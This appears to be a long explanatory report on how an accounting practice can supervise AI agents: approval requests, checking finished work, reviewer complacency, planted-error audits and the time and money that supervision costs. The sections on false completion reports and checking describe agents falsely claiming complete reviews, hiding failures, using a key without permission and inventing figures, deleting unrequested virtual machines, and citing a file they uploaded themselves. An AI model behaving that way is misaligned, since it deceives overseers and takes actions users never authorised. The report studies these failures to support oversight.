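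The opposing argument is that frequent approval requests give people little real control. If testers approve 86% of clearly dangerous commands, requiring human approval for every command mostly produces a record that someone clicked. With fewer requests, people could give each one more attention, and a classifier could handle the remaining commands.

Anthropic's evidence supports the second half of this argument better than the first. The classifier clearly beat the testers on obvious dangers. But even early in a session, before many requests had tired them, the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. Asking less often would help, but it would not by itself make people good approvers. Mitchell and colleagues could reply that poor approval screens are a reason to design better ones, and that a classifier from the same company as the agent may share some of its blind spots.

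The missile alarm suggests that a better request would include a second source of information, since that is what let people catch the error. An accountant who sees only the agent's draft and its reasons for it has nothing to check them against, so she will probably approve a plausible mistake even if the agent rarely asks for approval.

OpenAI's advice to developers combines the two positions. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the model should make reasonable assumptions that the user can reverse, state them and keep working, but check in before doing anything irreversible or destructive. An app can also let the model ask the user a question while it continues work that doesn't depend on the answer. This removes much of the pressure to answer quickly, and that pressure is one reason people click without reading.

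The practice therefore gives the accountant a single weekly list of reminders to approve, instead of having the agent ask about each of the 27 separately. Beside each client's name, a program, not the agent, prints the address from the client list, the papers the office has logged as received, and the date anyone last contacted the client. She can strike out a name or open a draft, and reminders she hasn't approved are not sent. Her approval covers only that list. She approves each letter with attachments separately, because an apology wouldn't repair the worst mistake that could happen with one.

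## Checking finished work

When the accountant opens a finished piece of work, she can see the output, any changes the agent made in other systems, its closing message and, if she looks for it, the log of its actions. None of these shows a step the agent should have taken but skipped.

Suppose the practice asks the agent to go through the café's 60 purchase invoices for the year and list any duplicates (another invented case). The agent reports that it reviewed all 60 and found two, both of which are real duplicates. But it opened only 45 invoices, and there is a third duplicate among the other 15. The accountant won't discover the third by checking the two on the list, however carefully she does it. A correct list can also come from a bad process. If the agent had found all three by comparing file names, its list would be right this year but wrong as soon as a supplier named its files differently.

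### False reports of completion

*MCAIR* (2026), a paper on detecting unfaithful reports, defines an agent's final report as unfaithful if it leads the user to believe the agent completed the task as required when it did not. A report that admits the failure is faithful. The paper treats whether the task was completed and whether the report indicates success as separate yes-or-no judgments.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when nothing prevents the agent from doing the work. The researchers gave twelve models five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, such as vetting mathematical proofs or deciding whether payment software was ready for release. All the files fitted into each model's context. The instructions put no pressure on the agent and asked it to report how it had scoped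 its review. A program then checked the log and counted a file as touched if the model had received at least one line found in no other file.

The agents failed this lenient test in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, they either claimed to have covered everything or didn't mention the gap.

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted a gap | Left a gap unmentioned | Falsely claimed a complete review |
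|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two of the five jobs) | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

Agents admitted a gap in 152 runs. In the other 988, they had touched every file only 366 times (37%), so a review with no admitted gap was still usually incomplete. Models that were similarly thorough also differed in how often they admitted gaps. GPT-5.6 Sol touched every file about as often as Claude Opus 5, but it admitted the gap in only 3 of its 59 incomplete reviews, compared with 25 of 61 for Opus 5.

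An agent might be excused for not mentioning some of the files it skipped, since a sensible reviewer can ignore irrelevant ones, but not for claiming to have read files it never opened, as happened in 36% of runs. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed the team's planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file. These rates may not carry over to an assistant reading client mail, because the jobs were mostly software work, a language model classified the reports, and the test didn't include GPT-6 Astra.

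*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts false claims by type. The largest group, 235 claims or 69.3%, overstated the agent's success. In some, the agent called unfinished work complete, and in others it said the software would handle a condition that it didn't. In one case, an agent had to give new, rebuilt and recovered database tables the same indexes. Two tests passed and the agent announced "All tasks complete," but its code stopped before adding the indexes to tables with a certain kind of key. An office agent might make the same mistake by reporting that it had reminded every client with missing papers when it had skipped those with two businesses.

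Agents also hide problems they run into. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on tasks with broken tools or missing files and found that they concealed the failure and took actions nobody had requested. OpenAI has seen the same behaviour in its own testing. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, a model used a programming key without permission while looking for earnings figures for a California county. It never found the figures, so it made them up and presented them as coming from a legitimate source.

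Anthropic and OpenAI now test for false reports before releasing a model. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims". Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents (helper agents it starts) without verifying them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests for deception about code and for what the model does when its search tool is broken.

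OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 has a separate page on "Blocker Deception", where a blocker is something that stops the work. GPT-6.2 Astra's tendency to leave out known obstacles also appeared in GPT-6.2 Sol, which was released with it, according to the passage that thezvi quotes. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a report that Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures, but warns that the headline omits what OpenAI compared it with. An accountant could work much as before if the rate rose from 1% to 2%, but would find the agent's reports nearly useless if it rose from 20% to 40%.

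Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI held back the model partly because it didn't accurately disclose its actions in some tests. A newer model may therefore describe its work less accurately than its predecessor did, even if the work itself is better.

### A procedure for checking

The accountant should form her own view before she reads the agent's. She begins by restating what she asked for and what a complete answer would contain, which is all 60 invoices compared by supplier, date and amount. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns of anchoring bias, which makes people more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. In an experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that designs that made people think first, such as by asking for their answer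 before showing the computer's, reduced overreliance on wrong advice, though people liked those designs least. If the agent started the work unprompted, she looks instead for a standing instruction that covers it. Without one, the work may be a scope violation even if it is good.

Next she checks the effects in the real system, still without reading the summary. If she struck three names from the list of 27 reminders, the sent folder should contain 24 messages, none of them to those three clients. A business whose agent can post to the ledger would compare the ledger's closing balance with the bank statement, and one whose agent books meetings would check the date and invitees in the calendar.

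Checking that the number of items matches the request isn't enough. OpenAI describes a user who authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines. The model couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the processes running on them and removed working files. A summary saying that three machines had been cleared would have been true, but it wouldn't have revealed the substitution.

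The accountant now reads the agent's message as a list of claims and opens the sources behind those she would act on, usually amounts, dates and statements about what a client agreed to. She checks whether each source exists, whether it supports the claim, and who wrote it. Checking who wrote it would have exposed the agent that uploaded its own file in order to cite it. At the practice, the agent's memory note that the café's year ends in June doesn't count as evidence until she has traced it to a document from the café.

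To look for omissions, she needs a list that the agent didn't write. She can use the 60 invoice numbers in the folder and have a program mark the ones the agent never opened. She then checks how the agent handled awkward cases, such as an invoice in a foreign currency or a supplier that changed its name. If the agent didn't mention one of these cases, she has reason to look at it.

Finally, she samples the log that the program recorded, not one that the model wrote. A long run can have hundreds of steps, so she doesn't read them all. She searches for tool errors and looks at what the agent did after each one, because an agent that hits an obstacle has to stop, find another way or pretend it succeeded. She also reads the last check before the agent declared the task finished, and a few random steps.

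### What is cheap to check

A reviewer can confirm in a minute that a listed duplicate is real, because both invoices are there to compare, but confirming that there are no others takes about as long as the original job. In most office work, it is likewise much faster to check that something exists than to check that nothing is missing.

| Output | Quick check | What the quick check misses |
|---|---|---|
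| Appointment | Open the calendar entry | Whether the client wanted the meeting |
| Reminder to a client | Compare the missing papers with the office's record | Papers that a colleague filed in the wrong folder |
| Bank reconciliation | See whether the totals agree | Errors that cancel out, and expenses in the wrong category |
| Summary of new tax guidance | Open the passages it cites | A relevant exception that it leaves out |
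| "No duplicates found" | Count the invoices opened | Duplicates in the invoices that the agent opened but misread |
| Tax return | Compare it with last year's | A new source of income |

The tasks in the last two rows take nearly as much work to check properly as to do. The practice can check them fully, accept some risk, or change the task so that its output is easier to check. For example, if the agent has to produce a table with one row per invoice, showing supplier, date and amount, the accountant can sort it and see most duplicates herself. She can also compare a few rows with the invoices, which she couldn't do if the agent only reported that there were no duplicates.

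### Why reviewers miss errors

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a contradiction in the control rooms of factories and power plants. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. But even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens. A person also can't check a computer's decisions as they happen if the computer makes them because it can weigh more information faster than people can. The operator also loses the skill to do the job by hand, even though she is left with the hard cases.

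*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reviewed the later experiments. Complacency, or checking an automated system too little, appeared mainly when people had other tasks competing for their attention. Automation bias led to errors of omission, when people missed a problem because the system didn't warn them, and errors of commission, when they followed the system's wrong advice. Both experts and beginners showed these tendencies, and neither practice nor instructions reliably removed them.

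A 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh shows how strong complacency can be. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. They caught about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about 82% when it varied. They had no such trouble when monitoring the engines was their only task. The accountant, who reviews drafts between phone calls, is closer to the participants who also had to fly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* makes a similar point about agents, whose users have to pursue their own goal, grant permissions, judge accuracy and anticipate consequences at the same time.

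Experiments on people reviewing agents' work are newer and smaller. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) began with 12 users, who accepted plausible outputs without checking them thoroughly and realized this only in retrospect. In the main experiment, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes left a hidden defect. Every participant experienced all three conditions, and the researchers recorded their actions, eye movements, physiological signals and their own assessments.

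Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident, so their confidence was a poor sign of whether they had checked well enough. Some made only generic checks. Others never produced the evidence that would have revealed the defect, and some saw such evidence and misread it. An accountant could fail in all these ways with the café's missing March statement. She might check the letter only for tone and spelling, not think to look through last week's scans, or see the statement in another client's folder and assume it belonged there. More reading time wouldn't help unless she also knew what to look for, so the procedure starts with what a complete answer would contain.

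These were programming tasks with defects planted by the researchers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a qualitative study of software developers, criticises the field for relying on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. At work, people know their clients and face the consequences of their own mistakes, which should make them more careful, but they also review far more outputs than participants in experiments do.

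A recent medical study supports Bainbridge's warning about lost skill. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so the patients or the workload may also have changed. If the effect is real, it appeared within months and in experienced doctors. An accountant who stops writing letters and reconciling accounts herself may likewise become worse at noticing errors in the agent's work.

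### Taking part before the end

A person can also contribute earlier, by correcting the plan or answering questions during the work. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), by Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju, tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out one action at a time in a simulated environment. The researchers varied whether users could edit the plan and whether they took part in carrying it out.

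The agents did well when the plan was good and users stepped in when needed during execution. But users too easily trusted plans that only looked plausible. A user can therefore edit a plan without finding its faults, and editing may make them more comfortable with a bad plan. The agents ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is long out of date. Current models write better plans, but their bad plans probably also look more plausible.

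Microsoft's research prototype *Magentic-UI* (2025) lets people edit the agent's plan, interrupt it and take over its browser. A guard requests approval for actions based on whether developers marked each kind as always, maybe or never irreversible. It always asks the user before a file upload, never asks before scrolling, and uses a language model to decide whether to ask before a button click. On the GAIA assistant tasks, the system completed about 30% alone and about 52% with help from a simulated user, a language model that had extra information about how to solve the task.

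Much of that improvement must come from the extra information, and real users won't always have any. An accountant who doesn't remember the envelope at the front desk can only approve the plan or reword it. Involving users early can also add work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites experiments by Shao and colleagues in which collaborating with an agent improved results for both real and simulated users, but communication problems added steps in the simulated version.

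These experiments compared more involvement with less, but they didn't compare involvement with a careful final review that took the same time. They support asking people for missing facts early, but don't show that watching the rest of the task is worthwhile. The accounting practice therefore has the agent list its assumptions before a long job, for example that the café's invoices are all in one folder. The accountant corrects the list and returns when the job is done.

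### Testing the remedies

**Planted errors** measure a reviewer's attention and give her more to find. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching images for an object missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Airport security plants false images of weapons in X-rays of luggage. J. Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) found that letting people experience an automated system's failures during training reduced their complacency but didn't eliminate it.

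Suppose the practice hides 20 wrong drafts among those the accountant reviews over a few months, and she catches 15, or 75%. If she also caught 6 real errors in that time, there were probably about 8 (6/0.75), and she missed about 2. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. With only 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. Software must also stop every planted draft from being sent. The practice can test the agent in the same way by adding a known duplicate to the invoices, as Smyth and colleagues did with their planted defects.

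**A second model as reviewer** is inexpensive and doesn't get tired. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code and found that it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. It also reported bugs that didn't exist, though people working with the model reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model alone. The main weakness is that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions.

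Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5 of 100 letters are wrong and the second model flags 3 of them along with 10 good ones. An accountant who reads only the 13 flagged letters saves most of her time but sends 2 wrong ones. If she reads the flagged letters and skims the rest, she may do little better. The second model is most useful for a narrow comparison. In the test of file reviews, a program listed the files that the agent hadn't touched, and the judge model only had to compare that list with the report. The accounting practice gives its second model the request, the source documents and a similar list, but withholds the agent's explanations. It uses a model from another maker, which reduces shared mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. It doesn't count a subagent's claim to have checked the work as a second review.

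**Required evidence** works poorly if the agent supplies it. The agents in that test misreported their coverage even though the instructions asked them to describe it. Guo and colleagues changed the instructions to prevent concealment but achieved only limited reductions. The practice's program therefore prints "45 of 60 invoices opened" above the agent's report, like the message count in the briefing. The count doesn't show whether the agent understood the 45 invoices it opened.

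**Random audits** test the whole arrangement, including the reviewer. Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that people in a simulated flight task made fewer errors of omission and commission when they knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The possibility of an audit won't make an agent more careful, so any such effect at the practice comes from the staff.

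Audits also find new faults, but they often miss rare ones. Suppose a colleague picks 5 finished letters at random each week and writes her own version of each from the original papers before reading the agent's. If a change to the model has introduced a fault into 10% of letters, the chance of catching it within four weeks is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. For a fault in 1% of letters, it is 18%. Writing her own versions also keeps her in practice at the work she checks.

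## Counting what supervision costs

All of this checking takes time, and the accounting practice wanted an agent in order to save time. To find out whether it still does, the practice has to add up its supervision cost. This is the human time spent on instructing, approving, checking and repairing, plus the loss from errors that get through. For one kind of work, such as drafting replies, the account for a day is:

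daily saving = n·h − [S + n·r + n·e·c·f + n·e·(1 − c)·L]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| n | Drafts a day | 20 |
| h | Minutes to write a reply by hand | 5 |
| S | Minutes a day on instructions and upkeep | 10 |
| r | Minutes to review a draft | 1.5 |
| e | Share of drafts with an error | 0.1 |
| c | Share of those errors that the reviewer catches | 0.8 |
| f | Minutes to repair an error she catches | 6 |
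| L | Minutes lost to an error she misses | 60 |

Writing the 20 replies by hand would take the accountant 100 minutes. With the agent, she spends 10 minutes on instructions and 30 on reading the drafts. Two drafts are wrong on an average day. She catches 1.6 of these errors and repairs them in 9.6 minutes. She misses the other 0.4, or two a week, and each takes up an hour later, which averages 24 minutes a day. The total is 73.6 minutes, so the agent saves her 26.4 minutes a day.

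If she skims each draft in half a minute and catches only 40% of the errors, reading takes 10 minutes a day instead of 30. But 1.2 errors a day get through, she loses 72 minutes to them, and the time saved falls to 3.2 minutes. If she sends everything unread, she spends 30 minutes a day more than if she had written the replies herself.

She could also direct each step. Suppose this takes 4 minutes a draft, including corrections, and lets through 0.1 errors a day. With the same 10 minutes of upkeep, the total is 96 minutes, so she saves 4. In this example, directing each step saves about as much as skimming, and careful reading saves far more than either.

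### Which numbers change the answer

The table changes one number at a time. It assumes that when an accountant directs each step, the number of errors they miss rises and falls with the number of wrong drafts.

| Minutes saved a day | Careful reading | Skimming | Directing each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 26.4 | 3.2 | 4 |
| 5% of drafts wrong | 43.2 | 41.6 | 7 |
| 2% of drafts wrong | 53.3 | 64.6 | 8.8 |
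| Only 5 drafts a day | −0.9 | −6.7 | −6.5 |
| A missed error costs 3 hours | −21.6 | −140.8 | −8 |

How closely to read the drafts depends most on their error rate. Skimming saves more time than careful reading when fewer than about 4.6% of drafts are wrong. In the practice's trial, 12% of the agent's drafts were wrong. At that rate, careful reading saves about 20 minutes a day, while skimming loses 12 minutes. The practice keeps its separate check on attachments however good the agent becomes, because the average loss doesn't show the risk of a rare disaster.

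The catch rate matters nearly as much, and the practice knows it less well. The test with planted errors narrowed the accountant's true rate only to between about 51% and 91%. Depending on where the rate falls in that range, careful reading could lose up to 5 minutes a day or save up to 38.

Directing each step is better when errors are hard to spot in a finished draft. If careful reading catches fewer than 59% of them, directing is the better choice because it saves 4 minutes. The letter asking the café owner for her March statement is one such error, and the accountant is likely to catch it only if she directs each step.

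Directing each step can also be the best method when missed errors take a long time to put right. In the table, all three methods do worse than working by hand at three hours an error, because the formula assumes that an accountant working alone makes no mistakes. If she also lets through 0.1 errors a day in letters she writes herself, she loses 18 minutes a day to them. Compared with working by hand, directing each step then saves 10 minutes a day, while careful reading still loses 3.6. With that allowance, directing is better than careful reading once a missed error takes more than about two and a quarter hours to put right. Papers for the tax authority probably meet both conditions, since errors in them are hard to see and take a long time to correct.

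Upkeep is easy to underestimate. The weekly audit of five letters takes a colleague 25 minutes, or 5 minutes a working day, which reduces the daily saving from 26.4 minutes to 21.4. The trial on 60 past emails took longer. Staff spent 5 hours writing out what each correct reply must contain, at 5 minutes an email, and another 7.5 hours reading 300 drafts. The practice needs about 28 working days of savings to make up that time. If the agent's maker changes the model every two months and staff read 300 new drafts each time, retesting takes about 40% of the time the agent saves. A smaller retest would be quicker but would miss more errors.

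The first term, n·h, can overstate the time saved. It should include only work that somebody would otherwise have done. If a proactive agent writes a report that nobody would have written, it has saved no time, however long the report would have taken by hand. The report may still be useful, but the practice has to show how useful it was, for example by counting the late filings that a list of flagged clients prevented.

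### Evidence from software teams

Most field evidence on these costs comes from software development, because programmers started using agents early and their tools record each code change and review. The results may not apply to client letters.

The closest study of review load is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before it is merged. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 active developers were writing an average of 44.3 a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The researchers also compared each developer's output before and after starting to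 use AI, adjusting for company-wide changes in each month. Their main estimate of the gain associated with AI use is smaller, at 1.46 times. The exact size of that gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

Human review didn't keep up, because the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. After adjusting for size, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer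 to get from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month.

In the formula's terms, the company let n grow and put less human attention into each item. Whether this was worthwhile depends on how many errors got through and how much harm they did, and the study gives only rough evidence of either. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, so a sudden drop in quality is unlikely. But the share of reversed changes doesn't reflect defects that nobody has found yet, or code that has become harder to maintain.

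The practice could run into the same limit. If the accountant has 45 minutes a day for reviewing, she can read 30 drafts carefully. Any further drafts have to wait or go out unread. An unread draft saves 5 minutes of writing but loses an average of 6 minutes to errors, so the practice gains nothing by having the agent write more than she can read.

Larger samples also show that gains in writing code shrink by the time software is released. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub with records of their AI use in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. Coding activity rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with autonomous agents. Software releases rose by only 30%, according to a summary of the paper in Robeco's *Code vs. ship*. The researchers found moderately more new apps in four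 app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. At an elasticity of zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. In the standard formula, an elasticity of 0.25 makes output (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where A is AI effort, H is human effort and both start at 1. The equal weights are illustrative and don't come from the paper. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. However large A becomes, output can't rise by more than 26% unless H also rises.

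Long tasks also need human help while they are under way. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that over half of its researchers' successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks had involved at least one human intervention. The figure is approximate because an AI classifier judged the outcomes and left out uncertain ones. Such help takes little time relative to a long task. Suppose a six-hour job needs two interventions of 10 minutes, and the accountant takes another 12 minutes each time to get back into her own work. She spends 44 minutes and still saves more than five hours. But a single 22-minute interruption takes more than four times as long as writing a five-minute letter. Somebody also has to be available, because an agent that needs an answer at ten in the evening may do nothing more until morning.

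Users name many of the same costs that appear in the formula. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, analysed a survey at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. Among 67 substantive answers from technical staff about how they had lost time with coding agents, 49% described wrong or poor output, 24% trouble with the tools themselves, 21% prompting and steering, and 18% checking. One person described reaching a point where prompting and reviewing took more time than the agent saved.

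### Email, office and clinical work

Field experiments outside software development mostly test assistants that wait for a request, so they show how much time help with writing can save, but not how much work it takes to supervise a proactive agent. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Eleanor Dillon and colleagues studied 7,137 office workers in 66 firms and randomly gave some of them an AI tool built into their email, meeting and writing software. In the second half of the six-month experiment, those who used the tool spent about two hours less on email each week, or 24 minutes a working day, which is close to the saving in the practice's example. The researchers found no change in the amount or kind of work people did.

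Doctors' replies to patients are closer to the practice's letters, and early results with AI drafts were less encouraging. Patricia Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested AI-written draft replies with 162 clinicians at Stanford, who used about a fifth of the drafts on average. They spent no less time on their replies, though they reported less workload and exhaustion. At the University of California San Diego, Ming Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024) found that physicians with AI drafts took about 22% longer to read messages and spent the same time replying, while their replies were about 18% longer. The models behind these drafts are out of date, and better drafts should need less rewriting, but the accountant will still have to read them.

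Hospitals have also measured AI scribes, which listen to an appointment and draft the notes. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) collects several of these studies. With one product, 99 clinicians spent about 46 seconds less on records per patient than before. With another, 332 physicians saved 57 seconds per note. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would save between 15 and 19 minutes a day at those rates. In the first study, time spent on records after working hours rose significantly, so the product may have moved some of the work to the evening.

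Studies of automated briefings are rarer. *The Daily Dose* (2026) describes daily summaries of patients' records in a radiation oncology department. Users estimated their daily time savings by ticking ranges, and the midpoints of those ranges add up to about 560 minutes a day across everyone who answered. Individual estimates varied widely, and the savings didn't always mean less time spent reading records, perhaps because some clinicians still checked the originals.

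Workers in general save less time than the experience of enthusiasts suggests. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found in a survey that people who had used generative AI in the previous week worked 3.8% less time on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half reported almost no change, and a few reported working longer. The survey covers every kind of use, from occasional questions to regular drafting, so its average is weak evidence of how much time a well-supervised agent saves.

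### Interruptions, switching and work for colleagues

The formula counts minutes of review as if they came in one block. If the 20 drafts arrive one at a time and each interrupts other work, supervision takes much more time. Even 2 minutes of lost concentration per draft would add 40 minutes a day, more than the 26.4 minutes saved. The practice therefore has the agent collect its drafts for two fixed review times, except drafts for clients with a deadline that day.

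People who run several agents at once also lose time switching between them. OpenAI reports that a growing number of its researchers run four or more agents simultaneously, counting subagents. METR (2026) examined records of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code and estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks where they used it. METR suggests that running more agents in parallel may have contributed to the higher figures. Its researcher called these figures a soft upper bound and believed the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

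*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005), by Jacob Crandall and colleagues, gives a formula for how many robots one person can manage. It divides the time a robot can work without attention by the time each interaction takes, then adds one. By this formula, the accountant could run six agents if each worked for 25 minutes between questions and needed 5 minutes of her time per question. If she also needed 5 minutes to recall what the agent was doing, each interaction would take 10 minutes and the limit would fall to three. In practice the limit may be lower still, because two agents can need her at the same time. She would also have no time left for her own work.

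Supervising agents can be tiring even when the agents save time. In the JetBrains survey, 31% of technical staff who evaluated a coding agent said agents increased their mental load, while 51% said agents decreased it. One respondent wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired." The mental load ratings had almost no relation to the hours people thought they had saved.

People who don't use the agent may also spend time dealing with its output. In the same survey, 55% of the 299 employees who answered had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them a mean of 1.6 hours a week. Among team leads the figure was 73%, compared with 50% among others. If one accountant at the practice skims her drafts and another answers the calls from confused clients, the first will look more efficient than the second, so L has to include the second accountant's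 time.

### Running charges

Makers charge for agents by subscription, by use, or both. Use is measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Suppose an hour of the accountant's time costs the practice $60, so that the 26.4 minutes saved each day are worth $26.40. A $20 monthly subscription would cost less than $1 a day, but metered use can cost far more. Anthropic says Claude Code costs large organisations an average of about $13 per developer per active day, and less than $30 for 90% of users. A charge of $13 a day would cancel about half of the practice's saving.

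An agent that runs all day can cost more than that. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* describes its analyst's use of OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, under a flat-rate Claude subscription. When Anthropic stopped covering such programs, he put the metered cost of his assistant at $25 to $50 a day, which he found unacceptable. He was a demanding user who also had the agent write code. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic was restoring support for outside agent tools, but with a separate credit meter. The monthly credit was $20 to $200, depending on the plan (SiliconANGLE, 2026). At the analyst's rate of use, even $200 would last only four to eight days. Once the credit runs out, subscribers either pay more or lose Claude access for these tools until the next month.

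Background checks cost money even when they find nothing. ClawDocs' *Heartbeat System*, a guide to OpenClaw, describes an agent that runs 48 times a day and usually finds nothing to do. If each check uses 2,000 tokens, as in an example by the blogger rezhajul, the daily total is 96,000 tokens, or about 29 cents at $3 per million. But a check that opens the mailbox and follows up on what it finds uses far more. *Estimate the Cost of Running AI Agents*, by the hosting company Railway, works through a run that costs about $0.40. At that rate, 48 runs a day would cost about $19, and six would cost $2.40. The practice can save most of this money by having an ordinary program check for new mail and start the agent only if there is some.

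Most of the cost comes from input, because the model receives the whole context again at every turn. At JetBrains, the median call sent the model about 400 times as many tokens as it returned. Telling the agent to write shorter replies would therefore save very little. Giving it one client's folder instead of the whole archive would save more, and the practice already does this for privacy.

Some plans limit the number of runs. OpenAI limits ChatGPT agent, the predecessor of dots, to 40 requests a month on Plus and 400 on Pro, according to its help page, and scheduled runs count towards the limit. A briefing every weekday would use about 22 of the 40. Railway recommends setting a spending cap before trying to make an agent cheaper, so that a fault can't run up a large bill. Reaching the cap can also stop the deadline warnings in the last week of the month, so the practice has a program email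 staff when 80% of the budget is spent.

Higher spending on AI tools doesn't reliably indicate more work. Agarwal and colleagues compared the token use of 404 JetBrains engineers with their commits (saved changes to code) over five weeks. In a week when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits. Some of the other tokens went to research and planning, which don't always produce a commit, and some went to output that people threw away. Token counts don't distinguish between these uses. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. The tool's cost per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold.

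### Estimated and measured savings

People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial in which experienced open-source developers did some of their tasks with AI and some without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the 16 developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, as Dubach recounts. They mostly used a code editor with a Claude 3.5 model, according to Platformer, so the measured slowdown is out of date, but developers may still overestimate how much time AI saves them.

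METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and the newly recruited ones about 4% less. Both confidence intervals (−38% to +9% and −15% to +9%) include zero. METR believes the true speed-up is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. Developers who ran agents in the background found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

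*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, found a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, so developers had some idea which tasks would benefit. But the reanalysis uses the same data, which still lacks the tasks that developers held back.

Self-reports remain much higher. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Their median estimate of the increase in the value of their work was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. METR had expected a gap, because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick to do but not worth much, such as making an interactive chart that a project didn't need. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more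 measures. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

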